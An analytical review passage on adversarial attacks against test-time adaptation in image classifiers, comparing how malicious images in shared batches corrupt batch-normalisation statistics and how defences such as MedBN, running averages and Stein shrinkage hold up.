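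None of these experiments isolates the effect of the parameter updates in a batch-normalised network, which would require fixing the statistics and attacking only the parameters. Wu and colleagues found that fixing the statistics in such networks removed all the accuracy gained from adaptation, but they measured this without an attack. In a separate run on a network without batch normalisation, malicious images raised the error through weight updates alone.

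### From the worst case to a real attacker

The experiments assume the worst case for what the attacker knows, but the attacker may not find the most damaging images because projected gradient descent can miss them. Wu and colleagues expected more steps or several random starts to improve their results. A high success rate therefore proves that damaging images exist and that keeping an image unaltered does not protect the person who submitted it. The 25.87% success rate on CIFAR-10-C does not prove that the other three quarters of the targets were safe.

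Park and colleagues later used the same attack, for the first two aims, to test MedBN. This makes it a common benchmark for defences, but a defence that withstands this search could still fail against a better one.

A real attacker would face obstacles that the experiments remove. The attacker must see the benign images, compute the malicious ones and get them into the same batch before the service processes it. With 200 images and 500 steps, the computation requires 100,000 forward and backward passes for each target. In the January 2023 preprint of their paper, Wu and colleagues acknowledged that full knowledge of the batch may be hard to obtain, since some users keep their images secret. The attacker also needs the network's current parameters, which change after every batch if the adaptation method updates them. An insider might manage all this, but the success rates don't measure how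 often an outsider would.

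## Experiments in which the attacker knows less

An outsider who sends images to a service would not normally see the network's current weights or the images that other people submit. Wu and colleagues gave their attacker access to both, so their results may overstate the danger from outsiders. Later experiments gave the attacker less information, but many of them also changed how the malicious images do harm. Most adaptation methods both recompute the batch statistics and update some of the network's weights, and an attack on the updates alone does not test the robustness of the statistics.

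### Poisoning a stream without seeing the network

*Test-Time Poisoning Attacks Against Test-Time Adaptation Models* (Cong, He and colleagues, 2023) assumes that the attacker knows which adaptation method the service uses, but not the network's design, its weights or even its outputs. The attacker trains a substitute network on images that resemble the original training data and designs malicious images against it, because adversarial examples made for one network often fool another. The attacker submits these images to the same stream as other users and cannot control when they arrive. The perturbation limit is 32/255.

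In the paper's best-known result, ten malicious images cut accuracy from 76.20% to 41.83%. The attack targeted test-time training, which updates much of the network by making it predict how far each image has been rotated. The networks in this test used group normalisation, so no image could affect another through shared statistics, and the fall in accuracy must have come from the weight updates. When a tenth of the stream was malicious, accuracy fell by 6.13 points.

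Cong and colleagues also attacked TENT and RPL, a similar method that trains on the network's own predictions. For both, they designed images that made the substitute network as uncertain as possible, to provoke misguided updates. They then measured accuracy on separate batches of benign images. These batches were normalised with their own means and variances, so any damage must again have come through the learned parameters, in this case the scales and shifts.

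Their attack on DUA is the only one that tests the normalisation statistics directly, because DUA updates nothing else. DUA takes one image at a time, makes 64 cropped, flipped and rotated copies, computes their mean and variance, and mixes these into running averages. The malicious images are ordinary images with random noise added, so the attacker needs no substitute network or gradients.

The effect of an attack on DUA depends heavily on its timing. With the settings in the paper, the $t$-th image has a weight of $0.1\times0.94^t+0.005$ in the running averages. The first ten images supply about 55% of the resulting mean, whereas ten images that arrive much later supply about 5%. An attacker who cannot control the order of arrival would therefore do most harm if their images happened to arrive early, or if they sent them just after the operator restarted the system. Cong and colleagues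 report that all four adaptation methods were vulnerable.

### Learning from the service's answers

In *On the Adversarial Risk of Test Time Adaptation* (Su, Li and colleagues, 2024), the attacker has the network's original weights, which are public for many popular networks, and sees its predictions for the attacker's own images, but can't see its current weights or other people's images. Every image the attacker sends to the service counts towards a budget, which rules out the common technique of sending many versions of one image to estimate a gradient. The budget is still generous, at half of all inputs, and each pixel can change by 0.3 of the full brightness range, almost ten times the usual limit of 8/255.

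The attacker keeps a private copy of the network. After each malicious batch, they adjust the copy until its predictions match those the service returned. They then design the next batch on the copy with 40 steps of projected gradient descent, none of which requires a query to the service.

Su and colleagues found that malicious images work better if their internal features look normal. For each image, the attacker computes the mean and covariance of the features entering each normalisation layer, and penalises any difference from those of the unaltered original. The aim is for the network to learn something wrong about ordinary images rather than strange ones. One attack on TENT raised the error on benign CIFAR-10-C images from 19.72% to 20.22% without this penalty, and to 54.07% with it. Images with normal features would also be harder for a robust estimator to recognise as outliers.

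The damage depended heavily on the adaptation method. Su and colleagues tested seven methods on small images with the most severe corruption. Their strongest attack raised the error under TENT to 73.86%, compared with 43.81% for a network that did not adapt. For CoTTA and ROID, which use averaging over time to keep the weights from changing too quickly, no attack raised the error by more than three points when the malicious batches arrived at regular intervals. On ImageNet-C, the strongest attack on TENT raised its error from 63.49% to 78.03%, which was still slightly better than not adapting.

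Su and colleagues concluded that earlier studies may have overstated the risk, but their evidence is weak for attacks through the statistics. The paper's formal definition puts malicious and benign images in one batch, but its account of the experiments describes malicious batches placed between benign ones. If the experiments were run that way, no malicious image contributed to the mean or variance used to normalise a benign image. Su and colleagues also adapted Wu and colleagues' attack to their own rules and found that it raised the average error over the seven methods only from 18.28% to 20.05%. That attack is designed to work within a shared batch, so it would be expected to have little effect across separate batches.

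*R.I.P* (2024) proposes an attack that requires even less knowledge. It reuses the network's own incorrect predictions, and the attacker doesn't need the weights, the training data or anyone else's images. The attack aims only to degrade the network's performance on at least one class, without choosing the label that any particular image receives.

### Attacking a shared batch without labels

Even an insider who can read the benign images would not usually know their correct labels, since nobody has labelled them. *On the Adversarial Vulnerability of Label-Free Test-Time Adaptation* (Rifat, Ashdown and colleagues, 2025) tests how much this matters. The attacker controls 40 of the 200 images in a batch and may change each pixel by up to 8/255. The malicious and benign images share the batch, so this experiment does test the batch statistics.

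When Rifat and colleagues replaced the correct labels in Wu and colleagues' indiscriminate attack with the network's own predictions, the attack lost nearly all its effect. On CIFAR-10-C with recomputed statistics and no weight updates, the benign error was 19.98% without an attack, 34.11% when the attack used the correct labels and 21.04% when it used the predicted ones. Rifat and colleagues attribute the weaker effect to errors in the predictions, but that explanation seems incomplete because about four in five of the predictions were right.

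Their own method, the Feature Collapse Attack, works on the features in the network's last layer instead of on labels. Trained classifiers tend to gather the images of each class around a common centre, well away from the centres of other classes. The attack breaks up this arrangement by pushing the benign images' features in three ways:

- away from the centre of the class that the network predicts
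- towards the average of the whole batch
- away from their values before adaptation.

This raised the error on CIFAR-10-C to 38.87%, more than the attack with correct labels did. On CIFAR-100-C and ImageNet-C, the two attacks were about equally harmful. The CIFAR-10-C result confirms that the earlier search did not find the most damaging images, even with more information.

Rifat and colleagues then gave the attacker the original weights instead of the current ones. The error was 36.03%, so most of the damage remained. The four methods that also update weights had similar errors, from 34.83% to 37.41%.

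The small loss of effect may come from random variation or some other difference between the two experiments, rather than from outdated weights. A method that only recomputes the batch statistics never changes the weights, so its original and current weights should be identical. Yet the attack lost 2.8 points against this method, slightly more than against any of the four that do change the weights.

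The attacker in these tests still sees other people's images. Nguyen and Nguyen list the Feature Collapse Attack as needing no access to users' data, but its calculation uses the features of every benign image in the batch.

### Attacking only the images that carry a trigger

Nguyen and Nguyen's own attacker has the original weights but doesn't know the current weights, the adaptation method or anyone else's images. The attacker wants the network to give a chosen label to any image that carries a trigger, such as a small patch in each corner or a faint wave pattern across the whole image. Someone must get the trigger into other people's images, for example by putting a sticker on an object they will photograph. The attacker must also supply part of the batch that contains those images. In the main tests, the attacker supplied half of a batch of 200 images, with a perturbation limit of 16/255,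 and 5% of the images carried the trigger.

The attacker prepares for unseen images by practising on images they already have. At each of 500 steps, they randomly divide these images into stand-ins for triggered, malicious and benign inputs, and run the mixture through the original network. They then alter the malicious images to move the network's predictions for the triggered ones closer to the chosen label. Because the mixture changes at each step, the final malicious images must work alongside many different sets of images.

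Nguyen and Nguyen tested five adaptation methods that adjust batch-normalisation layers, on three benchmarks and with both triggers. The attack success rate averaged 88% over the thirty combinations and ranged from 67% to 97%. With the trigger alone and no malicious images in the batch, at most 4% of triggered images received the chosen label.

The attack is also meant to leave the other predictions looking normal. On CIFAR-10-C, the frequencies of the predicted labels barely changed. Their divergence from the normal frequencies (zero for identical distributions) was 0.006, compared with more than 0.03 for the Feature Collapse Attack. Predictions can still be wrong when these frequencies are normal, because errors can cancel out, as when the network confuses cats and dogs equally often in both directions.

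Another measure, less favourable to the attacker, is how much an attack changes the network's tendency to label a benign image and an altered copy of it differently. In a test with the wave trigger, this change was about 20 for both the finished method and a version with no stealth aim. Simply adding the stealth aim to the attack aim cut the change to about 6, but also reduced the success rate from 87% to 38%. The finished method therefore hides well from an operator who only counts labels, but less well from one who checks whether predictions are consistent.

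The attack's success also depended on malicious images making up a large share of each batch. When that share varied evenly between 10% and 50% from batch to batch, the average success rate fell to about 60%. When the share was usually close to 10%, the rate was about 38%.

### Why images prepared on a copy still work

The attacker's copy predicts the malicious images' activations well because adaptation changes little of the network. DUA, for example, changes less than 1% of the parameters, and TENT changes only the statistics and the learned scales and shifts. The weights that detect edges and textures stay fixed, so an image that produces extreme values in the copy will usually produce them in the live network too. If the service recomputes its statistics for every batch and changes nothing else, the copy matches the live network exactly.

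The other people's images are harder to replace, but the attacker may not need each one. Changing a channel's mean shifts every benign value in that channel by the same amount, so an attacker can plan this part of the effect without knowing which images will be in the batch.

The attacker needs a rough estimate of the benign mean and variance, which similar images can provide. If a batch contains 100 independent benign images with one value each, the batch mean typically varies by a tenth of the values' standard deviation from batch to batch. An error of that size makes little difference to an attacker who plans to move the mean by a whole standard deviation.

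Forcing a chosen label on one unseen image is harder, because the attacker does not know which features to strengthen or suppress. A trigger puts known features into the victim's image, so the attacker can look for a shift in the statistics that makes the network give the chosen label when those features are present.

The copy becomes less reliable as the live network changes, especially if the harm comes through weight updates, because each successful attack then moves the live network further from the copy. Su and colleagues' attacker therefore keeps learning from the service's answers.

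### How much the missing knowledge costs

Two of the papers report results for the same attack when the attacker knows more or less about the weights. The table gives the benign error on CIFAR-10-C. The rows from Su and colleagues all use the same attack, which pushes the model towards confident wrong predictions on the malicious images.

| Experiment | No attack | Original weights | Copy updated from the service's answers | Current weights |
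|---|---|---|---|---|
| Su and colleagues, TENT | 19.72% | 38.09% | 54.07% | 56.75% |
| Su and colleagues, EATA | 18.03% | 23.28% | 45.20% | 52.32% |
| Su and colleagues, SAR | 18.94% | 21.86% | 26.80% | 27.38% |
| Rifat and colleagues, statistics alone | 19.98% | 36.03% | – | 38.87% |
| Rifat and colleagues, TENT | 19.72% | 35.98% | – | 37.95% |
| Rifat and colleagues, EATA | 23.05% | 37.41% | – | 40.15% |

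(SAR, like EATA, is a version of TENT that ignores unreliable inputs when it updates the parameters.)

In Su and colleagues' experiments, an attacker with the original weights caused between 15% and 50% of the extra errors that an attacker with the current weights caused. An attacker with an updated copy caused between 79% and 93%. In Rifat and colleagues' CIFAR-10-C experiments, an attacker with the original weights could still do about 85% or more of the damage. With statistics alone, the proportion was about 70% on both CIFAR-100-C and ImageNet-C.

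The most likely reason for the difference is how the malicious images affect the network. Those that share a batch with benign images act immediately, through statistics that the network recomputes for each batch, so earlier changes to the weights matter less. Malicious images in separate batches can act only by changing the weights over time. However, the experiments also differed in their networks, corruption levels and perturbation limits, and Rifat and colleagues' attacker could see the benign images, so comparing the results cannot establish the reason.

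None of these experiments measures how much less effective an attack is when the attacker cannot see the benign images in a shared batch. Su and colleagues hid the benign images from the attacker, but apparently also put them in a separate batch. Nguyen and Nguyen tested an attacker that cannot see the benign images in a shared batch, but they report no version of their headline experiments in which the attacker can see everything.

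Their success rates also can't be compared with Wu and colleagues'. Nguyen and Nguyen count triggered images, which already contain a pattern the attacker chose, whereas Wu and colleagues attacked unaltered images. The trigger attack also used half of the batch and a perturbation limit, while Wu and colleagues' main attack used a fifth or less and no limit. Su and colleagues call the benign error an "attack success rate", so their 73.86% against TENT includes mistakes the network would have made anyway and does not mean that the attacker chose the label in 73.86% of cases.

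### From simulations to deployed services

All these experiments are simulations on standard benchmarks, and Nguyen and Nguyen state that they did not target any deployed system. There appears to be no public evidence of such an attack on a real service, or of a commercial service that computes normalisation statistics across different customers' inputs. Cong and colleagues write that test-time adaptation is already in use in areas such as autonomous driving and medical diagnosis, but for autonomous driving they cite the paper that proposed DUA, which is evidence of research on the application rather than of deployment.

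Exposure depends on whether strangers' inputs contribute to the same batch statistics, running averages or weight updates. Batching alone creates no risk if the network uses fixed stored statistics, and one customer can't affect another if the service adapts a separate copy of the network for each. A car that adapts to its own camera images doesn't share batches with strangers, but someone could still put a misleading object in front of it.

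The attacker's share of a real batch would also depend on the traffic. To supply half of an average batch, an attacker would have to send as many images as all the other users together. An attacker who sends 5% of the traffic would supply an average of ten images to each batch of 200. If images join batches at random, fewer than 0.5% of batches would contain twenty or more of the attacker's images. Sending images in a short burst could raise the share, especially when traffic is low, but an operator could notice the burst or limit how many images each customer contributes to a batch.

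## Experiments with more robust estimates of the statistics

An operator can keep adapting to the current batch and still limit an attacker's influence by using more robust estimates of the statistics. Park and colleagues tested this with MedBN, which subtracts each channel's median and divides by the root of the mean squared deviation from that median. They put MedBN layers into networks trained with ordinary batch normalisation, without retraining the networks. They then ran Wu and colleagues' attack on these networks, with an attacker who could see the whole batch and knew the defence.

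### Replacing the mean with a median

All the images had the most severe level of corruption. Each batch of 200 included 40 malicious images on the two small-image benchmarks and 20 on ImageNet-C. The table shows the results for networks that only recompute their statistics.

| Benchmark | Centre and scale | Error without attack | Targeted attack success rate | Error under indiscriminate attack |
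|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C (ε = 0.2) | Mean, standard deviation | 14.92% | 83.91% | 31.02% |
| | Median, mean squared deviation | 15.19% | 19.16% | 22.34% |
| | Median, MAD | 18.40% | 2.93% | 23.46% |
| CIFAR-100-C (ε = 0.2) | Mean, standard deviation | 40.08% | 91.78% | 59.80% |
| | Median, mean squared deviation | 40.77% | 2.80% | 48.55% |
| | Median, MAD | 46.13% | 0.13% | 53.41% |
| ImageNet-C (ε = 0.1) | Mean, standard deviation | 66.62% | 97.78% | 81.46% |
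| | Median, mean squared deviation | 69.55% | 0.36% | 69.74% |
| | Median, MAD | 85.08% | 0.27% | 84.99% |

MedBN worked best on ImageNet-C, where the 0.36% success rate appears to be four successes in 1,125 attacks. The indiscriminate attack raised the error by about 15 percentage points with means and 0.2 with medians. But using medians also raised the error without an attack by about three points. Su and colleagues measured an error of about 82% at this severity for a ResNet-50 that keeps its stored statistics, so MedBN preserved roughly four fifths of the benefit of adapting.

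The protection was weaker on small images. On CIFAR-10-C, nearly one in five targeted attacks still succeeded, whereas less than 2% would succeed by chance. The indiscriminate attack added about seven percentage points to the error on CIFAR-10-C and eight on CIFAR-100-C, compared with 16 and 20 points under ordinary batch normalisation.

Park and colleagues tested seven adaptation methods, and replacing the mean with the median lowered the success rate of targeted attacks for all seven on every benchmark. Against TENT, ETA and SAR, which also update the learned scales and shifts, these attacks succeeded on CIFAR-10-C 72% to 77% of the time with means and about 18% with medians. ETA and SAR leave unreliable inputs out of their updates, but this did little to stop the attack because the network was confident about the malicious images. In batches that were 20% malicious, at least 15% of the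 images that passed such filters were still malicious.

The defence also worked in other networks. On CIFAR-10-C, it cut the attack's success rate against a Wide ResNet from 86.67% to 24.53%. In another experiment, a network labelled every pixel of a street scene, and one image in each batch of three was malicious. The attacker imposed a chosen label on a chosen pixel 69.17% of the time when the network used means, and never when it used medians.

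### Success below the breakdown point

A median has a breakdown point of 1/2, but attacks on it succeeded when the attacker controlled far less than half of the batch. The next table gives the results for CIFAR-10-C as the number of malicious images rises, and the largest shift that those images could cause in the median of a Gaussian channel, in benign standard deviations.

| Malicious images in 200 | Largest shift of the median | Targeted success, mean | Targeted success, median | Error under indiscriminate attack, mean | Error under indiscriminate attack, median |
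|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.07 | 21.60% | 7.07% | 19.07% | 16.42% |
| 20 | 0.14 | 42.00% | 10.27% | 22.98% | 18.00% |
| 40 | 0.32 | 84.00% | 19.20% | 31.02% | 22.34% |
| 60 | 0.57 | 96.67% | 26.80% | 40.14% | 28.00% |
| 80 | 0.97 | 99.47% | 38.27% | 50.52% | 34.24% |

With 80 malicious images, only 40% of the batch, the error on benign images was more than twice its normal level. The error grew steadily with the attacker's share, as the maximum bias does, so an operator could learn little about the risk from the breakdown point alone.

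An estimate of the statistics can resist targeted attacks and still be vulnerable to indiscriminate ones. Against MedBN on CIFAR-100-C, a targeted attack with 80 malicious images produced the chosen label only 4.27% of the time, but an indiscriminate attack with the same number raised the error from 40.77% to 61.44%. Perhaps the attacker can still push an image across a nearby class boundary but can seldom push it to one particular label out of the 99 incorrect ones.

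MedBN was a weaker defence in small batches. With about a fifth of the images malicious, cutting the batch from 200 images to 16 raised the success rate of targeted attacks from 19.16% to 29.14% on CIFAR-10-C and from 2.80% to 12.65% on CIFAR-100-C. With ordinary means, the success rate on CIFAR-10-C stayed between 84% and 88% at every batch size. Park and colleagues' figures do not support their statement that attacks become harder in smaller batches because there is less malicious data.

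Repeating the CIFAR-10-C attack with a perturbation limit of 8/255 reduced the success rate from 83.91% to 58.00% with means, but only from 19.16% to 16.13% with medians. One explanation is that extreme values help an attacker to move a mean but not a median. The search may also have made poor use of the larger perturbation limit when it had to work through medians.

### Why a better-protected scale costs so much

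Replacing the mean squared deviation with the MAD almost eliminated successful targeted attacks. Their success rate on CIFAR-10-C fell to 2.93%, close to the 2% expected by chance at the network's error rate. But on ImageNet-C, the network misclassified 85.08% of images even without an attack, which is worse than ordinary batch normalisation under attack and slightly worse than not adapting at all.

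The learned scale of each channel explains much of this drop in performance. During training, the network fitted that scale to values divided by their standard deviation. The ratio of the standard deviation to the MAD depends on the shape of the data, and is 1.15 for evenly spread values, 1.48 for Gaussian values and 2.08 for exponential ones. Dividing by the MAD therefore enlarges some channels much more than others. The next normalisation can't restore the balance between channels, because the layer in between has already added them together.

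The distortion is greatest for features that are usually absent. Suppose a channel is at 5 in a tenth of positions and near 0 everywhere else, with Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.1. Its mean is 0.5 and its standard deviation is 1.5, so ordinary batch normalisation turns the 5 into 3. MedBN turns it into 3.2. The channel's MAD is only about 0.08 because it depends almost entirely on the noise, so dividing by it turns the 5 into more than 60. Including the factor of 1.4826, which Park and colleagues left out, would still give more than 40.

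Such errors could build up over the 53 normalisation layers of ResNet-50, which may be why accuracy fell less in the 26-layer network used for small images. The two experiments cannot confirm this because they also differ in the images and the number of classes. Neither experiment shows how much accuracy a network would lose if it were trained with the MAD from the start.

### Relying more on stored statistics

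An operator can also keep the mean and variance but give the current batch less weight. Park and colleagues tested running averages that start from the stored statistics and give each new batch a weight of 20%. They also tested Wu and colleagues' defence, which blends fixed stored statistics with batch statistics in most layers and uses the stored ones in the last layers. None of the methods in this table updates the learned parameters.

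| Method | Targeted success: CIFAR-10-C | CIFAR-100-C | ImageNet-C | Error under indiscriminate attack: CIFAR-10-C | CIFAR-100-C | ImageNet-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Batch mean and variance | 83.91% | 91.78% | 97.78% | 31.02% | 59.80% | 81.46% |
| MedBN | 19.16% | 2.80% | 0.36% | 22.34% | 48.55% | 69.74% |
| Running averages | 18.18% | 8.71% | 11.02% | 21.65% | 46.89% | 73.21% |
| Blending | 33.91% | 16.62% | 32.18% | 27.96% | 55.43% | 77.28% |
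| Running averages with MedBN | 8.67% | 1.60% | 0.27% | 17.77% | 43.35% | 70.22% |
| Blending with MedBN | 8.76% | 2.00% | 1.07% | 19.06% | 47.84% | 69.24% |

Running averages of ordinary means protected about as well as medians on CIFAR-10-C, but medians were clearly better against targeted attacks on the other two benchmarks. The two defences work well together, since a median limits what one batch can contribute and averaging reduces the weight of that contribution.

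These figures are for a single attacked batch after a run of clean ones, the easiest case for a running average. On CIFAR-10-C, the error was about seven percentage points higher when the attacker contaminated every batch. Some of this increase may have another cause, because the error also rose between the two experiments, from 31.02% to 35.30%, for a network that recomputes its statistics for each batch and so is unaffected by earlier ones.

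Both defences protect the network by making it adapt less, which reduces accuracy when the stored statistics fit the images badly. Under the indiscriminate attack, blending cut the error on CIFAR-10-C images with altered brightness from 20.82% to 13.61%, but raised it on images with Gaussian noise from 35.74% to 38.78%. Blending should weaken the attack in both cases, so the extra errors on noisy images probably come from statistics that no longer match them.

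The trade-off was even clearer in the Wide ResNet. Blending reduced the success rate of targeted attacks from 86.67% to 25.87%, but it raised the error under the indiscriminate attack from 37.30% with batch statistics alone to 42.95%. Su and colleagues measured an error of 43.81% for a network of the same type that did not adapt, so blending under attack was barely better than not adapting. With MedBN and no blending, the error was 29.63%.

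Wu and colleagues' other defence was to start from an adversarially trained network. This should weaken malicious images that must stay within a perturbation limit, but there is less reason to expect it to work against the main attack, which has no such limit. Park and colleagues add that adversarial training lowers accuracy and that an operator who has only the finished network can't use it.

### Was the attack on MedBN strong enough?

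A defence can appear robust because the attack used to test it was weak. Park and colleagues attacked the network with its median layers in place, but they used 100 steps, whereas Wu and colleagues used 500. Each step moves a pixel by 1/255 of the brightness range, so 100 steps could move it by at most 0.39 of the range. The shorter search probably weakened the attack. With ten malicious images and ordinary means instead of medians, Wu and colleagues succeeded 46.80% of the time on CIFAR-100-C, and Park and colleagues only 16.80%, even though Park and colleagues used more severely corrupted images, which should have been easier to attack.

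#### The adaptive attack

Park and colleagues also designed an attack specifically for MedBN. It adds a penalty to the attacker's loss,

$$\bigl|\operatorname{med}(\text{malicious})-\operatorname{med}(\text{benign})\bigr|,$$

which pulls the median of the malicious samples towards that of the benign ones. They tested it with TENT on CIFAR-10-C.

| Attack | Success with ordinary means | Success with MedBN |
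|---|---|---|
| Plain, with the current weights | 72.36% | 18.36% |
| Plain, with the original weights | 53.73% | 11.20% |
| With the added penalty | 31.87% | 7.47% |

The attack with the penalty succeeded less than half as often as the plain one, even against ordinary batch normalisation, so it is an easier test and MedBN's resistance to it adds no evidence of robustness. An attacker can shift a channel's median only if most of the malicious values lie on the same side of the benign centre. The penalty instead encourages the attacker to match the malicious median to the benign one, which puts about half of the malicious values on each side. The attacker can then still inflate the scale, but mostly cannot move the centre.

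#### Gradients through a median

The plain attack has a different problem, which researchers call gradient masking. Software that computes gradients typically assigns the median's whole gradient to the middle value, which is one of 51,200 in a layer with 200 images and 16 × 16 positions. If the malicious and benign values overlap, the middle value belongs to a benign image about four times in five. The attacker still receives gradients through the scale, but almost none that show how to move many values across the median together.

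A smooth approximation would give the attacker a better gradient. The median $\eta$ is the point at which $\sum_k\operatorname{sign}(x_k-\eta)=0$. If the attacker replaces the sign function with $\tanh((x_k-\eta)/\tau)$ when computing gradients, then

$$\frac{\partial\eta}{\partial x_i}=\frac{w_i}{\sum_k w_k},\qquad w_k=1-\tanh^2\!\left(\frac{x_k-\eta}{\tau}\right).$$

Every value within about $\tau$ of the median now has a useful gradient. As $\tau$ grows, all the weights approach 1 and each value's gradient approaches $1/m$, as for an ordinary mean. An attacker can therefore take this limit by preparing the images on a copy of the network with ordinary batch normalisation. Values above the benign centre that raise the mean also raise the median, though by a limited amount.

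Nguyen and Nguyen prepared malicious images on a copy of the network with ordinary batch normalisation and used them against MedBN. About 80% of the images that carried the trigger received the chosen label. They also argue that median layers mainly hinder the search for malicious images, and that changes to the statistics under ordinary batch normalisation carry over to a median.

Their 80% is not directly comparable with the 19.16% reported for MedBN, because their targets carried a trigger. If the attacker also supplied half of the batch, as in their main tests, the share of malicious images was at the median's breakdown point, where the median's guarantee no longer applies. Repeating the transfer attack with 40 malicious images in 200 and unaltered targets would give a fairer comparison.

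Another of their tests shows how easily a defence can look stronger than it is. Their original attack succeeded only about 13% of the time against CoTTA, which averages a network's weights over time. After they applied simple changes to the malicious images, such as blurring, cropping and flipping, the success rate rose to about 41%, although they had not optimised the attack against the averaging.

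Su and colleagues mainly suggest defences that change how the network updates its weights. These include ignoring low-confidence predictions, adapting on several altered copies of each image, averaging the weights over time and resetting some weights at random. This approach suits their experiments, in which the malicious images apparently arrived in separate batches. In that setting, a median could help only indirectly, by changing how the network learns from the malicious batches, because the benign batches contain no malicious values to remove.

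### Stein shrinkage

Ivolgina and colleagues start from a different statistical idea. In 1961, Willard James and Charles Stein showed that when someone estimates three or more means at once from Gaussian data, pulling all the estimates towards a fixed point reduces their total expected squared error. A normalisation layer estimates one mean per channel, so the same method can be used there. For $d$ channels with a vector of means $\boldsymbol\mu$, variances $\sigma_j^2$ and $m$ values in each channel, the layer uses

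$$\boldsymbol\mu_{\text{JS}}=\left(1-\frac{(d-2)\,s^2}{\|\boldsymbol\mu\|^2}\right)\boldsymbol\mu,\qquad \sigma^2_{j,\text{JS}}=\frac{m}{m+1}\,\sigma_j^2+\lambda V.$$

Here $V$ is the geometric mean of the $d$ variances, and $\lambda$ lies between 0 and $4m(d-1)/\bigl((m+1)((m-1)d+2)\bigr)$. The variance has a separate formula because sample variances are not Gaussian.

The correction to the variance is usually tiny. With 64 channels and 51,200 values in each, $\lambda$ is at most 0.00008, and in a late layer with 512 values per channel it is at most 0.008. The correction matters mainly for channels with almost no variance of their own, where it keeps the layer from dividing by a number close to zero. By Ivolgina and colleagues' formula, the corrected variance is slightly smaller than the uncorrected one in any channel whose variance is more than about four times $V$. This contradicts their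 argument that the corrected variance is always larger, which would make the layer less sensitive to changes in its input.

The correction to the mean depends on $s^2$, which the paper defines as the "estimated variance of the corresponding vector". In the classical formula, $s^2$ is the sampling variance of a single mean, and the correction would be negligible when each mean is computed from thousands of values. If $s^2$ is instead the variance of the means across channels, the correction can be drastic. For 64 channels whose means average zero, it would multiply each mean by 2/64, so the layer would subtract only about 3% of the batch mean. An attacker would then have little influence over the centre, because the layer would hardly use the batch mean.

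#### Accuracy under attack

Ivolgina and colleagues trained a nine-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10 with each kind of layer. The table gives the accuracy for batches of 64. The fast gradient sign method takes a single step to the edge of the perturbation limit.

| Layer | No attack | Fast gradient sign method, r = 0.03 | Projected gradient descent, r = 0.03 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary batch normalisation | 81.70% | 0.10% | 0.19% |
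| Shrunken mean only | 80.60% | 26.82% | 13.65% |
| Shrunken mean and variance | 80.78% | 43.29% | 32.05% |

These are large gains for a small loss of accuracy on ordinary images. But the attacks are ordinary adversarial examples, in which the attacker alters the same image that the network misclassifies. No batch in the experiments mixes benign images with an attacker's, so the experiments do not test whether shrinkage protects other users.

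The attacks were also weak, and Ivolgina and colleagues don't describe adapting any to the shrinkage. On CIFAR-10, their projected gradient descent takes five steps of 1/255, so the steps can move an input by only about 0.02 in total, less than even their smallest limit of 0.03. Yet the full method's accuracy fell from 32.05% to 8.44% as they raised the limit to 0.3. The five steps can't have caused this drop, but a random starting point within the larger limit may have. If so, the results at higher limits mostly measure resistance to random noise.

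#### The model of an attack

The theory assumes that an attack is noise independent of the data, with zero mean and tails no heavier than a Gaussian's. An attacker who contaminates a batch instead pushes many values in the same direction. Adding independent zero-mean noise with a standard deviation of 5 to all 51,200 values in a channel typically moves the mean by only 0.02. Setting a fifth of the values to 5 moves it by 1 when the benign mean is 0.

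Ivolgina and colleagues claim that shrinkage always reduces the expected squared error under their noise model, but their proof for the mean contains a mistake. One step requires the average of $1/W^2$ to be at most 1 divided by the average of $W^2$, where $W$ is the squared length of the noisy vector, but Jensen's inequality implies that it is at least that large.

The theorem also fails if the noise is strong enough. Suppose the noise moves the vector of means by a distance $y$ towards or away from zero, with equal probability. This satisfies the paper's assumptions. When the true means are far from zero and the sampling variance is 1, a direct expansion shows that shrinkage increases the expected squared error if $y^2>(d-2)/2$. The text before the theorem includes the condition that the noise is sufficiently small, but the theorem itself omits it.

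The random noise in the experiments does not fit the theory either. Ivolgina and colleagues call it "sub-Gaussian-like", but the density they give is that of a Cauchy distribution, whose tails are so heavy that it has no mean or variance. Unless they clipped it, this noise contains extreme outliers. At their 3% noise level, accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 30.17% with ordinary batch normalisation and 61.70% with shrinkage, again for batches of 64. This is some evidence that shrinkage helps against scattered outliers, but not that it helps against outliers an attacker has lined up in one direction. Ivolgina and colleagues say they did not aim to build an estimator that is insensitive to attacks. A single extreme value can still move the shrunken mean arbitrarily far, so its breakdown point is no better than that of an ordinary mean.

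## Experiments on training with and without batch normalisation

Batch normalisation may also make a network easier to fool with an ordinary adversarial example. When the layer uses stored statistics, it only multiplies by and adds fixed numbers, so an engineer can usually merge it into the weights before it and remove it without changing the network's predictions. Any extra weakness must therefore lie in the weights that training with the layer produces. Researchers look for it by training networks with and without the layer and attacking both.

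### Matched networks under attack

Galloway, Golubeva and colleagues (2019) reported in *Batch Normalization is a Cause of Adversarial Vulnerability* that batch normalisation cuts accuracy on attacked and noisy images by double-digit percentages on five datasets. They mostly used VGG networks, a plain design that was developed independently of batch normalisation and can often be trained without it. Their main attack was 20 steps of projected gradient descent. The perturbation limits were small, at about 4/255 for SVHN (photographs of house numbers), 2/255 for CIFAR-10 and less than 1/255 for ImageNet.

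| Images and network | Learning rate | Clean accuracy, without / with the layer | Accuracy under attack, without / with the layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN, 8-layer VGG | Same | 92.6% / 94.5% | 27.1% / 10% |
| CIFAR-10, 8-layer VGG | Same | 87.9% / 88.7% | 52.9% / 35.7% |
| CIFAR-10, 13-layer VGG | Ten times higher with the layer | 91.7% / 93.0% | 40.3% / 28.5% |
| CIFAR-10, Wide ResNet | Apparently the same | 94.6% / 95.9% | 20.3% / 14.9% |
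| ImageNet, 16-layer VGG | Unknown | 90.4% / 91.5% | 32.8% / 22.0% |
| MNIST (handwritten digits), two hidden layers | Apparently the same | 97.95% / 97.88% | 66.7% / 22.9% |

(The ImageNet figures count a prediction as correct if the right class is among the network's top five. The Wide ResNet "without" the layer uses a special initialisation called Fixup and keeps one batch normalisation layer near the end.)

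Batch normalisation lowered accuracy under attack in every row, though sometimes by less than ten points. Random noise also hurt the batch-normalised networks more on the small images, with accuracy on MNIST falling to 76.6%, compared with 93.0% without the layer. On ImageNet, however, the 16- and 19-layer networks handled noise four to five points better with the layer.

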